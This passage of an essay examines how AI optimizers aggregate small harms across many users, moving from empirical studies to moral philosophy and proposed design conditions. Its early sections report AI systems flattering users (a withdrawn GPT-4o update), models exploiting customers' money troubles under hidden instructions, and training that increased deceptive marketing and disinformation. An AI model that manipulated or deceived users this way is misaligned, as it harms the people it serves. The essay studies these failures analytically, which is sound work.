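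Something similar seems to have happened in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

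OpenAI's tests mostly compared averages. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The episode supports the claim that optimizing for average approval can hide harm, but OpenAI published no figures on how many people the update harmed or whether a vulnerable minority suffered most.

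Real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations mentioned earlier. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model that Anthropic trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the potentially more harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and they note that people may simply want to defer to the AI.

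Objectives other than approval are also risky. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models in simulated markets, elections and social media. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This last figure is relative to an initial rate, so disinformation may still have been rare after the increase.

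### Averages and small groups

Researchers noticed the effect of averages on minorities before chatbots became popular. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied systems trained to minimize average loss, a measure of how badly a system serves its users. A speech recognizer trained this way may work well overall but badly for people with an unusual accent.

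Suppose 90% of users are best served by a setting of −1 and 10% by a setting of +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from their best setting. The average loss is lowest at −0.8, where each majority user loses 0.04 and each minority user loses 3.24. The average includes every user's loss in full, but this setting is still close to the majority's best one because there are more of them.

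If badly served users leave, the minority shrinks and the next version of the system serves it even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this can happen even if two groups start equal in size and equally well served. In one of their simulations, small random differences grew until, after 500 rounds, one group had almost disappeared.

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the worst possible average loss for any large enough group of users, without needing to know who belongs to which group. They tested it on software that suggests the next word, with 1,000 participants who copied tweets in either African-American or standard American English. Among those given African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly among the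 others. They used these answers to simulate the longer-term effects.

This remedy has its own cutoff, ignoring every loss below it and giving extra weight to losses above it. That protects a small group with large losses, but it could hide a small loss to everyone, such as 9 cents each.

Privacy protection can also make a system neglect small groups. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can affect a result, so each person's marginal contribution is small by design. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) tests a common way of doing this, which caps how much each example can change the model during training and then adds random noise.

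Researchers trained a model to recognize handwritten digits, with only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy protection, the model recognized 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With it, the model recognized 77% and 98%. Rare examples would change the model more during training because it hasn't learned them yet, so the privacy method reduces their effect the most, and the noise it adds then obscures much of what remains. Limiting each example's effect or adding noise, without the other, reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%. Private training also reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English.

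Researchers have since tried to reduce these gaps. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) looks for ways to stop private training from reducing accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) describes later work by Esipova and colleagues, who measure how much accuracy each group loses to privacy and try to make the losses more equal.

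The same problem affects the training of chatbots on human preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that taking the majority's answer can under-represent some social groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found, in a controlled setting, that fitting one reward to everyone's preferences systematically serves minorities less well. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) adjusted each group's weight according to how well the model had served it so far. This made the results fairer while keeping overall scores competitive. However, the test covered only one small model and used survey data in which the groups may have agreed unusually often. These findings suggest that designers can reduce this neglect by changing how they combine people's preferences, without using a weaker optimizer.

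### Is the search at fault, or the objective?

The best reply to the whole argument is that an optimizer that counted every effect wouldn't make this mistake. If its objective included the full sum of losses, the AI in the 10-cent example would reject every wasteful option, and a stronger search would only make it better at finding good ones. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads earlier research in much the same way. It concludes that the gap between a measure and its target widens under optimization pressure but is a property of the measure, not of the optimizer's intent.

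This account of where the neglect comes from seems right, but no designer can measure everything, so every real optimizer probably has some omissions to exploit. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps, so the quality of the objective matters more as capability grows. The claim that search makes existing omissions more harmful is therefore much stronger than the weak claim that search causes optimizers to discount people. Even the stronger claim doesn't always hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether stronger optimization makes results worse depends on the measure, the available options and the setting.

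Whether greater capability would help depends on why the AI uses a cutoff. The AI may use it as a shortcut because adding up 100 million small losses takes too long. A more capable AI would then be able to drop the shortcut and would have a reason to, since it leads to worse results by the AI's own objective. But if the cutoff is part of the objective, as it would be if the company rewarded the AI for profit minus losses above 10 cents, a more capable AI has no such reason. It may understand that people are losing money and still get a higher score by taking it. Greater capability would not give the AI a reason to drop a logarithmic weighting of lives either, if that were part of the objective.

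An AI's ability to tell users apart can also help or harm them. In the case with settings of −1 and +1, an AI that recognized each user's group could give everyone their best setting and reduce all losses to zero. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, this ability let the model identify the users it could manipulate.

Capability alone cannot explain the differences in how recent models behave. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants and collected 619,600 replies. It first established which of two options a model recommended, then gave the model a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer said that money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. With it, the assistant used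 the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. Among the nine open models, assistants given a plain instruction exploited money problems 10.4 percentage points more often than they exploited a statement that money was no issue. They exploited customers' lack of knowledge slightly less often than its opposite, so they didn't target every weakness. Under the same instruction, GPT-4.1-mini promoted the company's option about two-thirds of the time and the three Gemini models roughly nine times out of ten, while the newer GPT-6.1-sol never did so in more than 2.1% of its replies. Its result is evidence that a newer model needn't be worse, though the study doesn't show whether capability or specific training made the difference. All 15 models were following instructions,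 so the results are little evidence of what a search would find on its own.

Models are also becoming better at influencing people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

An experiment could vary the objective and the strength of the search separately. Researchers could build a simulated service with 100 million users and train models of several sizes to run it. Some models would get a reward that excluded losses below 10 cents, and others a reward that included every cent. All would receive written instructions to care about every user's losses. The researchers would then add up the users' actual losses.

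Both views predict that the full reward would prevent most of the harm, so that comparison alone would reveal little about which view is right. They disagree about the models trained with the cutoff. If the argument from selection is right, larger models and longer searches should do more uncounted harm. If greater capability corrects the error, larger models should follow the written instructions, avoid the uncounted harm or report the flaw in the reward. The researchers could also test whether models drop a cutoff that is only a shortcut. They could give another group of models the full reward, set up the task so that calculating small losses takes a lot of computation, and see whether the larger models calculate them anyway.

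If an AI merely overlooks small costs, the costs of the options it chooses should be spread over the whole range below 10 cents, much like those of the options it considered. If its search is exploiting the cutoff, they should cluster just below 10 cents, and the cluster should move if somebody changes the cutoff to 5 cents. A company could look for such clusters in the records of a system already in use, provided that the records include the options the system rejected.

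## Whether adding up people's interests is itself the mistake

An AI that counted every cent would reject the wasteful options in the 10-cent example. But suppose another option gives each of 100 million users two cents and makes one user lose a house worth $1 million. The gains total $2 million, so the same AI would approve this option without rounding anything to zero or leaving anyone out. The company could use half the gains to buy that user another house, which would remove most of the objection. But the philosophical debate is mostly about losses that money can't make up for.

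In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that very many people are enjoying. If the viewers' pleasures add up, a large enough audience outweighs Jones's pain. Most people think the size of the audience makes no difference. Scanlon explains this by arguing that the viewers' claims don't combine. A *claim* is a person's interest in getting help or avoiding harm, and its strength depends on what that person stands to gain or lose. The station should compare Jones's claim with each viewer's separately, and no viewer's claim is as strong as his.

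John Rawls had already made a more general objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid worse toothache later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls complained that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone in it were one person. Jones gets nothing in return for his hour of pain. On this objection, utilitarianism overlooks what philosophers call the *separateness of persons*. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a related argument that nobody experiences the sum of many small inconveniences, so nobody can have a complaint as large as that sum.

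Chappell answers that adding up interests doesn't require treating people as interchangeable. Someone who swaps one $10 bill for another has nothing to regret, but someone who cares about each person separately may decide that the match should go on and still regret Jones's pain. A forum post, *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, goes further and argues that people fully respect each victim only if they think five deaths by torture are five times as bad as one. This is a fair answer to the charge that utilitarians see people as mere containers for welfare, but it is little help to Jones, who still suffers for an hour.

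Parfit preferred a prioritarian explanation, which gives Jones's interests extra weight because he is much worse off than the viewers. Chappell illustrates its advantage with a plan to take a dollar from each of a billion poor people and give it all to someone rich. If claims never combined, the rich person's claim to a billion dollars would outweigh each poor person's claim to keep one dollar. Giving priority to the worse off avoids that result and still puts Jones's interests ahead of those of quite large audiences. But as long as the extra weight is finite, the interests of some number of viewers will outweigh his. Chappell accepts this and attributes our reluctance to our inability to grasp very large numbers.

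### Taurek's doubts about sums

John Taurek went further than Scanlon. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he argued that someone who can save either five strangers or one other stranger has no duty to save the five. In one of his arguments, as Parfit restates it, a bystander can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The owner of the arm may save it rather than the other person's life. Taurek thought that a bystander's duty must be the same as the owner's, so the bystander may save the arm too. Parfit replied that only the owner has this permission, because people may give some priority to their own arms and a bystander has nothing to lose. An AI that distributes help among strangers is nearly always in the bystander's position.

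Taurek also said he couldn't understand what it meant to add up different people's pains. Parfit answered that one person might sensibly judge fifty minor headaches to be worse than a migraine, because they involve more suffering. There is about as much suffering if fifty people have one such headache each. The writer C. S. Lewis had claimed that there is no sum of suffering because no one suffers it. Parfit asked why Lewis didn't also require a person to feel the whole sum at one moment, which would mean that a long illness involves no more suffering than its worst second.

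Parfit's reply shows that sums of suffering make sense, but not that the larger sum should always decide what we do. He discussed this gap using a case that spans two days. Yesterday many people were in agony while one person, Z, had a minor pain. Today Z will be in agony and the others will each have a minor pain, but we can help either Z or the others. If we help the others, Z will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. If we help Z, each of the others will have had the same. So we can't justify helping Z by saying that Z would be the worst off. And if there are enough other people, their minor pains today will add up to more suffering than Z's agony.

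Someone who would still help Z could agree with Taurek that many people's pains are no worse than one person's. Parfit suggested that they could instead accept that the many pains are worse in total but deny that we must always prevent the worse outcome. This allows numbers to matter when the harms are equal. Curran likewise grants that delaying enough train passengers might be worse than one man's death, but insists that a bystander must stop the train to save him.

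### Torture and dust specks

AI researchers probably know this dispute best from "Torture vs. Dust Specks", a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. It compares fifty years of torture for one person with a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye for each of 3↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, which is vastly larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky answered that the specks are worse.

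One argument for that answer moves from torture to specks in small steps. A thousand people each suffering a pain 1% milder than torture seems worse than one person suffering the torture. A million people with a pain 1% milder again seems worse than that, and so on. If torture is a billion times as bad as a speck, it takes about 2,060 steps to get down to specks. By then the number of people has roughly 6,200 digits, but it is still far smaller than 3↑↑↑3. Anyone who accepts every step and thinks that "worse than" is transitive has to agree with Yudkowsky. It is hard to give up transitivity, or to deny at some step that a thousand times as many people suffering almost as much is worse, but many people find his conclusion even harder to accept.

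Norcross (1998) reaches a similar conclusion in two steps, with more realistic numbers. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. It is also better for the five million to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for a day. So, by transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches.

Both comparisons seem reasonable. The risks seem worse than one death because about five people can be expected to die. They seem better than the headaches because each person would sensibly accept such a small risk to avoid a day's headache. Someone who considered only the expected deaths, or only each person's risk, might reject one of the comparisons.

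### Killing someone to prevent many small pains

McMahan approaches small harms by asking what a defender may do to prevent them. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors", each of whom gives a thousand people a barely noticeable pain for eight hours. No two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people each feel one slight pain. Each Inflictor causes as much pain in total as one of Parfit's Harmless Torturers, who all share the same thousand victims. Yet McMahan thinks it would be disproportionate to kill an Inflictor, or even to give her a hundred such pains at once, to stop her from causing one in each of a thousand people.

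The Harmless Torturers are liable to more harm because each one adds to other people's agony. If a defender can only kill all thousand or none, McMahan thinks she may kill them all. But she may not kill just one if the other 999 will go ahead, since that would hardly reduce anyone's pain. And if the thousand torturers share a single victim, she may not kill any of them, because killing them all would take away 30,000 to 50,000 years of life to spare one person eight hours of agony.

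Some philosophers have told McMahan that a defender may never kill a Harmless Torturer, because trivial pains don't add up to anything serious. He objects that ordinary torturers could then escape liability by reprogramming their buttons to spread each torturer's effects over all the victims. His own view leaves a smaller loophole, since a thousand people who want to torture one victim can protect themselves by dividing up the torture.

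On McMahan's view, a billion specks would count for little if each landed in a different person's eye, but for a great deal if they all landed in one person's eyes. But his cases are about how much harm a defender may do to wrongdoers, and the limits on killing a guilty person might not apply to a choice between helping one innocent person and helping many.

### Limited aggregation

Many people want to save Jones no matter how many viewers lose out, without agreeing with Taurek that numbers never matter. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) tries to justify the view that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death, but one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Such views are called *limited aggregation* because they add weaker claims together against a stronger one only if the weaker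 claims are close enough to it in strength.

*On Limited Aggregation* sets out how Voorhoeve's version works:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off that person would be without help.
4. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
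5. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking what people may refuse to give up for one another. Curran turns this into a test. If I could save a stranger's life by accepting a headache, I would have to accept it, so a claim to avoid a headache isn't relevant to a claim to avoid death. If saving the stranger would leave me permanently bedridden, I could refuse, so a claim to avoid that is relevant. This test relies on the same permission to favour oneself that Taurek used, but here the permission decides only which claims an outsider may add up. The outsider must still save whichever side has the greater sum.

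Limited aggregation protects Jones by disregarding the viewers, so it is also a rule for discounting individuals. Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 1,000, and only claims at least a quarter as strong are relevant to it. Five people with claims of 250 would then outweigh one death, but a billion people with claims of 249 would get no weight. The weight could instead fall gradually as claims get weaker, but claims far below the strongest would still get none.

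Limited aggregation ignores small losses only when someone on the other side has much more at stake, whereas the 10-cent cutoff ignores them no matter what the AI gains by imposing them. If a company wants to take 9 cents from each of 100 million people to make a modest profit, limited aggregation counts their losses in full, but it doesn't count them at all if the money would save someone's life. When the money would save a life, each person who loses 9 cents can be told that someone else has a greater need, an explanation the company can't give if it only wants a profit.

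In a recent draft, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Wu argues that this compromise is unstable. Suppose a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) wait a few extra minutes for an opera because a stage manager forgot to call the conductor. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about small harms are badly wrong, and we shouldn't trust them as a reason to delay an opera to help a stagehand who has collapsed. If it hardly matters, that is presumably because different people's interests never add up, even when nobody has a stronger claim. Wu prefers the second answer and compares moral importance to the ability to sprint. Usain Bolt is a better sprinter than either of two ordinary runners, but it makes no sense to ask whether he is better than the sum of their abilities.

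Defenders of limited aggregation could use Parfit's alternative and say that the delay matters enormously, but that it would still be wrong to leave the stagehand on the floor to prevent it. Wu is right that they would then have to explain why intuition fails in one case and not the other. They might say that we are bad at judging the size of a total but better at judging what we may ask one person to bear. That isn't obviously wrong, but it needs an argument. The comparison with sprinting is weaker, because Parfit did explain what the sum of fifty people's headaches means.

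### A year for one person or a minute for a million

Parfit later used repetition to argue against ignoring trivial benefits. It seems plausible that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. A year contains about half a million minutes. Suppose we face this choice once for each member of a community of just over a million people. Each time, we can give that person a year or give everyone else a minute.

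| What we choose every time | What each person gains in the end |
|---|---|
| A year for one person | 1 year |
| A minute for everyone else | More than a million minutes, or about 2 years |

If we always give the year, everyone ends up about a year worse off than they could have been. Likewise, if we always save one person from a year of pain rather than a million others from a minute each, everyone suffers an extra year of pain.

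It is less clear what this shows about a single choice. A doctor may be right to give one dose of a painkiller even though fifty doses would kill the patient. But early doses change the effect of later ones, and Chappell points out that this isn't true of the minutes. As long as people get them during ordinary life, and not all on their deathbeds, the millionth is worth as much as the first. So the single choice is worth as much as the average choice in the series, and giving everyone a minute does more good on average.

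This is a strong argument about which option does more good, but people may object to different things in a single choice and in a series. In a single choice, one person loses a year and nobody on the other side loses more than a minute. Over the series, everyone who receives the year gives up two years' worth of minutes for it, so nobody has reason to want the years. An opponent of full aggregation can therefore recommend the year in the single choice and the minutes in the series. That opponent still has to explain what to do on the first day, when we don't know whether there will be a second.

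### When hospital wards merge

In "Always Aggregate" (2018), Joe Horton argued that limited aggregation gives unacceptable results when we combine groups of people. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2025) uses an example about hospital wards to present this problem, and defends limited aggregation against it. Hart ranks four harms from worst to least bad: death, paraplegia, losing a limb and losing a finger. Two claims at one level balance one claim at the level above, and claims are relevant to each other if they are no more than two levels apart. Lost fingers are therefore relevant to paraplegia but not to death.

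| Choice | One side | Other side | Side we should save |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of wards | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The limbs |
| Second pair of wards | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | The fingers |
| After the wards merge | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | The death and the paraplegia |

Both losing groups win when they merge, though no patient's condition has changed. Hart explains this with a rule, Match by Closeness, which compares each claim with the nearest relevant one on the other side. After the merger, the rule matches the lost limbs with the paraplegia, so nothing is left to outweigh the death. The death then makes the lost fingers irrelevant. Hart thinks this gives people better explanations, since someone facing paraplegia would rather lose out to similar claims than to lost fingers.

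Some versions of limited aggregation have a worse problem. Suppose one ward has a dying patient and a second has 1,000 people about to lose a finger. We choose the dying patient. Then 100 people about to lose a limb join the first ward, and only five join the second. Under some versions, we should now switch to the second ward, because its five lost limbs outweigh the death and its 1,000 lost fingers outweigh the 100 lost limbs. Hart calls this problem devastating but avoidable, and Match by Closeness avoids it. No version can avoid the reversal after a merger, which Hart compares to a football team that wins although each of its players is weaker than the opposing player in the same position.

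Horton had anticipated the reply that reversals are acceptable. He imagined someone who can save one group with a button on the left and another with a button on the right. If limited aggregation treated the choices as one whenever the person could press both buttons at once, the right choice would depend on the length of the person's arms. Hart answers that only the connection between the choices matters, not arm length. There is one decision if saving the limbs means also saving the fingers, and there are two if each button works independently.

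This removes the absurdity about arms, but administrators can still change who lives by changing which groups must receive help together. An AI that allocates hospital resources might face many such groupings, some of which exist only because of how a programmer organized the budget. An AI with a logarithmic objective has a similar weakness, since it may save no one or everyone depending on whether it considers people together or one at a time. Full addition avoids this problem because it favours the limbs and fingers in Hart's example whether or not the wards merge, but it also lets fingers add up against a life.

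### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

When the effects of a choice are uncertain, we can measure people's claims in two ways. On the *ex ante* view, we look at each person's prospects, meaning what that person can expect before anyone knows how things will turn out. On the *ex post* view, we look at outcomes and ask what complaints there will be afterwards, whoever turns out to have them.

Suppose an additive to a city's water would cure a headache for each of a million residents but kill one of them at random. The additive seems fine if we judge it by each resident's prospects, because everyone gains a cure in return for a one-in-a-million risk of death, which people accept for less. But if we judge it by outcomes, limited aggregation forbids it, because somebody will die so that others can avoid headaches. The residents would then go without something each of them has good reason to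 want. Kowalczyk's *A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* (2024) also describes a case in which limited aggregation can favour an option that is a worse prospect for everyone.

Judging claims by people's prospects has its own drawback, because prospects depend on what the decision-maker knows. If a blood test could identify the resident whom the additive would kill, that person would have a claim against certain death instead of a one-in-a-million risk. A city that wanted to use the additive would then have a reason not to run the test. An AI with access to everyone's medical records might easily make such predictions, and it would be strange if it could keep someone's claim weak by not checking the records.

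Curran gives an example in which the choice between prospects and outcomes matters less than one might expect. Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that kills all 100 million people in a country, saving 50 lives in expectation. In terms of prospects, it would raise each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. Curran argues that such tiny risks aren't relevant to near-certain death, since someone who could save a choking child by crossing a slightly dangerous road would have to cross it. So Arthur should treat the patients.

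Judging by outcomes would favour the research if each person ran a separate risk, because about 50 more people would die without it. But a catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so Arthur can be almost certain that funding the research would save nobody. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million claims almost to nothing and again favours the patients. The same reasoning would let Parfit's nuclear engineer neglect a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people whenever the money could save one patient for certain. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to count expected deaths in full, at least when the possible harm on both sides is death.

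Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) argues that risk makes every form of limited aggregation inadequate. In Wu's retelling, a long corridor has an enormous number of buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else a ticket in a lottery with one ticket per button. At the end, the holder of the winning ticket dies. Pressing one button seems right, because people routinely impose tiny risks on others when they drive to buy someone aspirin. But pressing them all is certain to kill one person in exchange for curing a vast number of headaches, which limited aggregation forbids.

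Someone who judges acts only by people's prospects could avoid the problem by accepting that it is right to press every button. But most people who favour limited aggregation adopted it so that headaches could not add up to outweigh a life.

### Does making millions of decisions change the answer?

*Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) defends limited aggregation against Horton by showing that the difficulty comes from making a series of choices. The same conflict arises without risk. Suppose we ought to save 20 arms rather than one life, 20 fingers rather than one arm, and one life rather than any number of fingers. Suppose also that we have to make three choices about six islands with different inhabitants.

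| Day | One option | The other option | Better option taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

Taking the better option each day saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, but the other three options would have saved twice as many of each. Wu distinguishes between judging each choice only by what it affects that day (the *immediate perspective*) and choosing the best series as a whole (the *planning perspective*), and limited aggregation can't satisfy both.

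Wu argues that this conflict isn't unique to limited aggregation, because other common beliefs create it too. For instance, nobody seems to have a duty to give up a tiny fraction of a cent so that one stranger gains a dollar, but we ought to give up a dollar so that a vast number of strangers gain a dollar each. So each refusal in a long enough series is permissible, even though together they amount to a refusal that isn't. Horton objects that the planning perspective makes Monday's choice depend on whether a person with a weak heart will live until Wednesday. The immediate perspective has the opposite problem, since it allows a series of choices whose combined result it would rule out as a single choice. Wu replies that each objection assumes the other perspective, so a defender of limited aggregation only has to choose one of the two perspectives.

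For an AI that makes millions of similar decisions, planning seems more reasonable, because its developer is choosing a policy and knows that the series will happen. The comparison should then cover what each person gains and loses over the whole series. Whether this supports full aggregation depends on who those people are.

In Parfit's community, everyone takes a turn as the person who could gain a year. Full and limited aggregation both favour giving the minutes if they are applied to the series as a whole, since everyone gains overall. But suppose there are 1,000 patients with a rare illness and a million healthy people, and for each patient an AI can give either a year of life to that patient or a minute to every healthy person. If it always gives the minutes, the healthy people gain about 1,900 years in total and the patients lose 1,000, so exact addition favours the minutes. Yet each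 healthy person gains only 17 hours, while each patient loses a year. Because the patients never receive the minutes, Parfit's argument gives them no reason to accept the policy.

Repetition can still change the verdict by making small claims larger. With 100,000 patients, each healthy person would gain about 69 days, which might be enough to be relevant to the loss of a year. A defender of limited aggregation could then add up the claims of the million healthy people, and the total would probably outweigh the patients' claims. So making millions of decisions strengthens Parfit's argument when the same people take turns gaining and losing, but otherwise it mainly changes the size of the claims being compared.

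Suppose nobody yet knows who will get the illness, but it will strike 1,000 people at random out of 1,001,000. A policy of always giving the year is then worth about 525 minutes to each person in expectation, and always giving the minutes is worth about 999. Everyone's prospects are better with the minutes, even though 1,000 people will later lose a year each. Someone who judges policies by people's prospects can defend this one to the patients by saying that they once had the same chances as everyone else. That defence is much weaker if the AI adopts the policy after it has their medical records.

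## Conditions for an acceptable way of adding up

People will probably go on disagreeing about whether many small gains can outweigh one person's grave loss, but anyone who builds an AI still has to choose a way of adding up. Many of the failures described so far don't depend on that dispute, and a designer could avoid most of them by setting five conditions:

1. Sum effects before rounding them. Rounding a total to the nearest unit causes an error of at most half a unit. Rounding each of 10 million users' losses first can cause an error of half a unit per user, or 5 million units.
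2. Reach the same verdict however someone divides the decision into parts. Otherwise the verdict depends on who draws the boundaries, and an optimizer can get a harmful plan approved by splitting it up.
3. Assess policies as well as single acts. Some effects, such as a swing in an election, appear only when many responses combine.
4. Record the largest individual loss beside the total. A total loss of 10,000 units could mean that 10 million people each lost 0.001 of a unit, or that 10,000 people each lost a month's wages. The record has to follow each person over time, because if it started afresh with each of the 1,000 changes, it would show a largest loss of 0.001 every time.
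5. Keep some protections that no total can override. Adding more people can make a total as large as one likes, so without such protections nobody is safe from a large enough audience.

### Who would accept them

The table compares full and limited aggregators with contractualists. A *contractualist*, in Scanlon's sense, holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. In the simplest version, people object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection wins.

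| Condition | Full aggregator | Limited aggregator | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum before rounding | Yes | Yes, for relevant claims | Only within one person's life |
| Same verdict however divided | Yes | No | Only if the parts affect different people |
| Assess policies | Yes | Yes, when planning ahead | Yes |
| Record the largest loss | As information | Yes | Yes, and it often decides the matter |
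| Protections no total can override | Only as a guard against error | Yes, against much weaker claims | Yes |

If an AI calculates that killing someone would do enormous good, it has more likely made a mistake than found a real exception. That risk of error is a serious reason for a fixed rule against killing, and even someone who adds up every benefit and harm, however small, might want the AI to obey it.

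### Three cases

Suppose each of the 1,000 changes takes 0.001 of a unit from each of 10 million users, as before, but also gives 0.01 of a unit to each of 1.2 million people outside the service. Different outsiders benefit from each change.

| | One change | All 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to each user | 0.001 | 1 |
| Gain to each outsider who benefits | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total gain minus total loss | 2,000 | 2 million |

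A full aggregator approves any single change and also approves the whole set. A limited aggregator might count only claims at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim. This person approves any single change, since a user loses only a tenth of what an outsider gains, but rejects the whole set, since each user then loses 100 times what any outsider gains. A contractualist gives the same two verdicts. If either judged the changes one at a time, they would approve a result that they reject as a whole.

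Assessing the whole policy prevents this if the AI knows how many changes are coming. If it doesn't, a rule that no user may lose more than a tenth of a unit in total would stop the AI after 100 changes.

The next case is an update that saves each of 100 million users 20 seconds but kills someone with 40 years left to live. The time saved adds up to about 63 years, so pure summing favours the update if a year of users' time matters as much as a year of life. Rounding 20 seconds to zero would save the person's life, but it would also allow an update that wasted 20 seconds of everyone's time for no benefit. A specific rule against killing people for others' convenience is a better safeguard than rounding.

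Such a rule is harder to write when we consider policies rather than single updates. Suppose the company releases 1,000 of these updates and each kills one user at random. Each user saves 5.6 hours in total and runs a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing 40 years, an expected loss of 3.5 hours. Everyone's prospects improve, as with the additive in the city's water. A rule against any policy that will probably kill someone would also forbid companies from running large fleets of delivery vans.

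The rule could instead limit each person's total risk to, say, one in a million a year. The company could then release 100 such updates a year. But if the AI could tell from users' records whom an update would kill, that person's risk would be far above the limit, and the rule would forbid even one update.

Now suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 100 million users. Each user's risk is within the limit, so the rule allows the project. Multiplying before rounding gives 100 expected deaths, a danger that the individual protection misses. Almost any act could kill someone, so nobody can have absolute protection against every risk of death. A record of the largest possible loss also doesn't help much unless it includes how likely the loss is and how many people would suffer it together. An AI that counts every chance in full is still vulnerable to Pascal's mugger.

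### Where the conditions conflict

If a way of adding up must give the same verdict however someone divides a decision, then limited aggregation is ruled out. Hart discusses a case of merged hospital wards that shows this without any risk or repetition. *Aggregation with Constraints* proposes a more modest form of limited aggregation, intended to have fewer counterintuitive results.

A designer who prefers limited aggregation could require only that people fix the boundaries between decisions in advance, for reasons unrelated to the verdict. The AI then couldn't choose boundaries that favoured its plan.

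Absolute protections conflict with pure summing. If a protection holds whatever the total, the AI must sometimes reject an option with a better total, however much better it is. Giving someone's interests a huge but finite weight isn't enough to protect them, because enough small benefits to others can still outweigh it, as in the case of Jones and the football match. Protections can also conflict with each other when the AI can't keep two people above the minimum at once.

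A reasonable compromise is to maximize the total while limiting what any one person may lose over a whole period. The limit counts losses from a fixed starting point, so splitting a harmful plan into small steps doesn't get around it. How decisions are grouped can still matter a little. With a limit of 0.1, the AI would reject a change that takes 0.2 from a user, even if the next change would give it back, unless it considered the two together. Below the limit, the AI adds up trivial gains just as a full aggregator does, so the choice of limit matters a lot.

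### When ignoring a small effect is defensible

Treating a small effect as zero is most defensible when nobody knows whether it is good or bad, the effects of different decisions are unrelated, nothing selects for harmful effects, and measuring the effects isn't worth the effort.

Suppose each of the 1,000 changes is equally likely to raise or lower every user's welfare by 0.001 units, independently of the others. After all the changes, users will typically be about 0.03 units from where they started, compared with a full unit if every change is harmful. But if 55% of the changes are harmful, each user can expect to lose 0.1 units, or a million units across all users.

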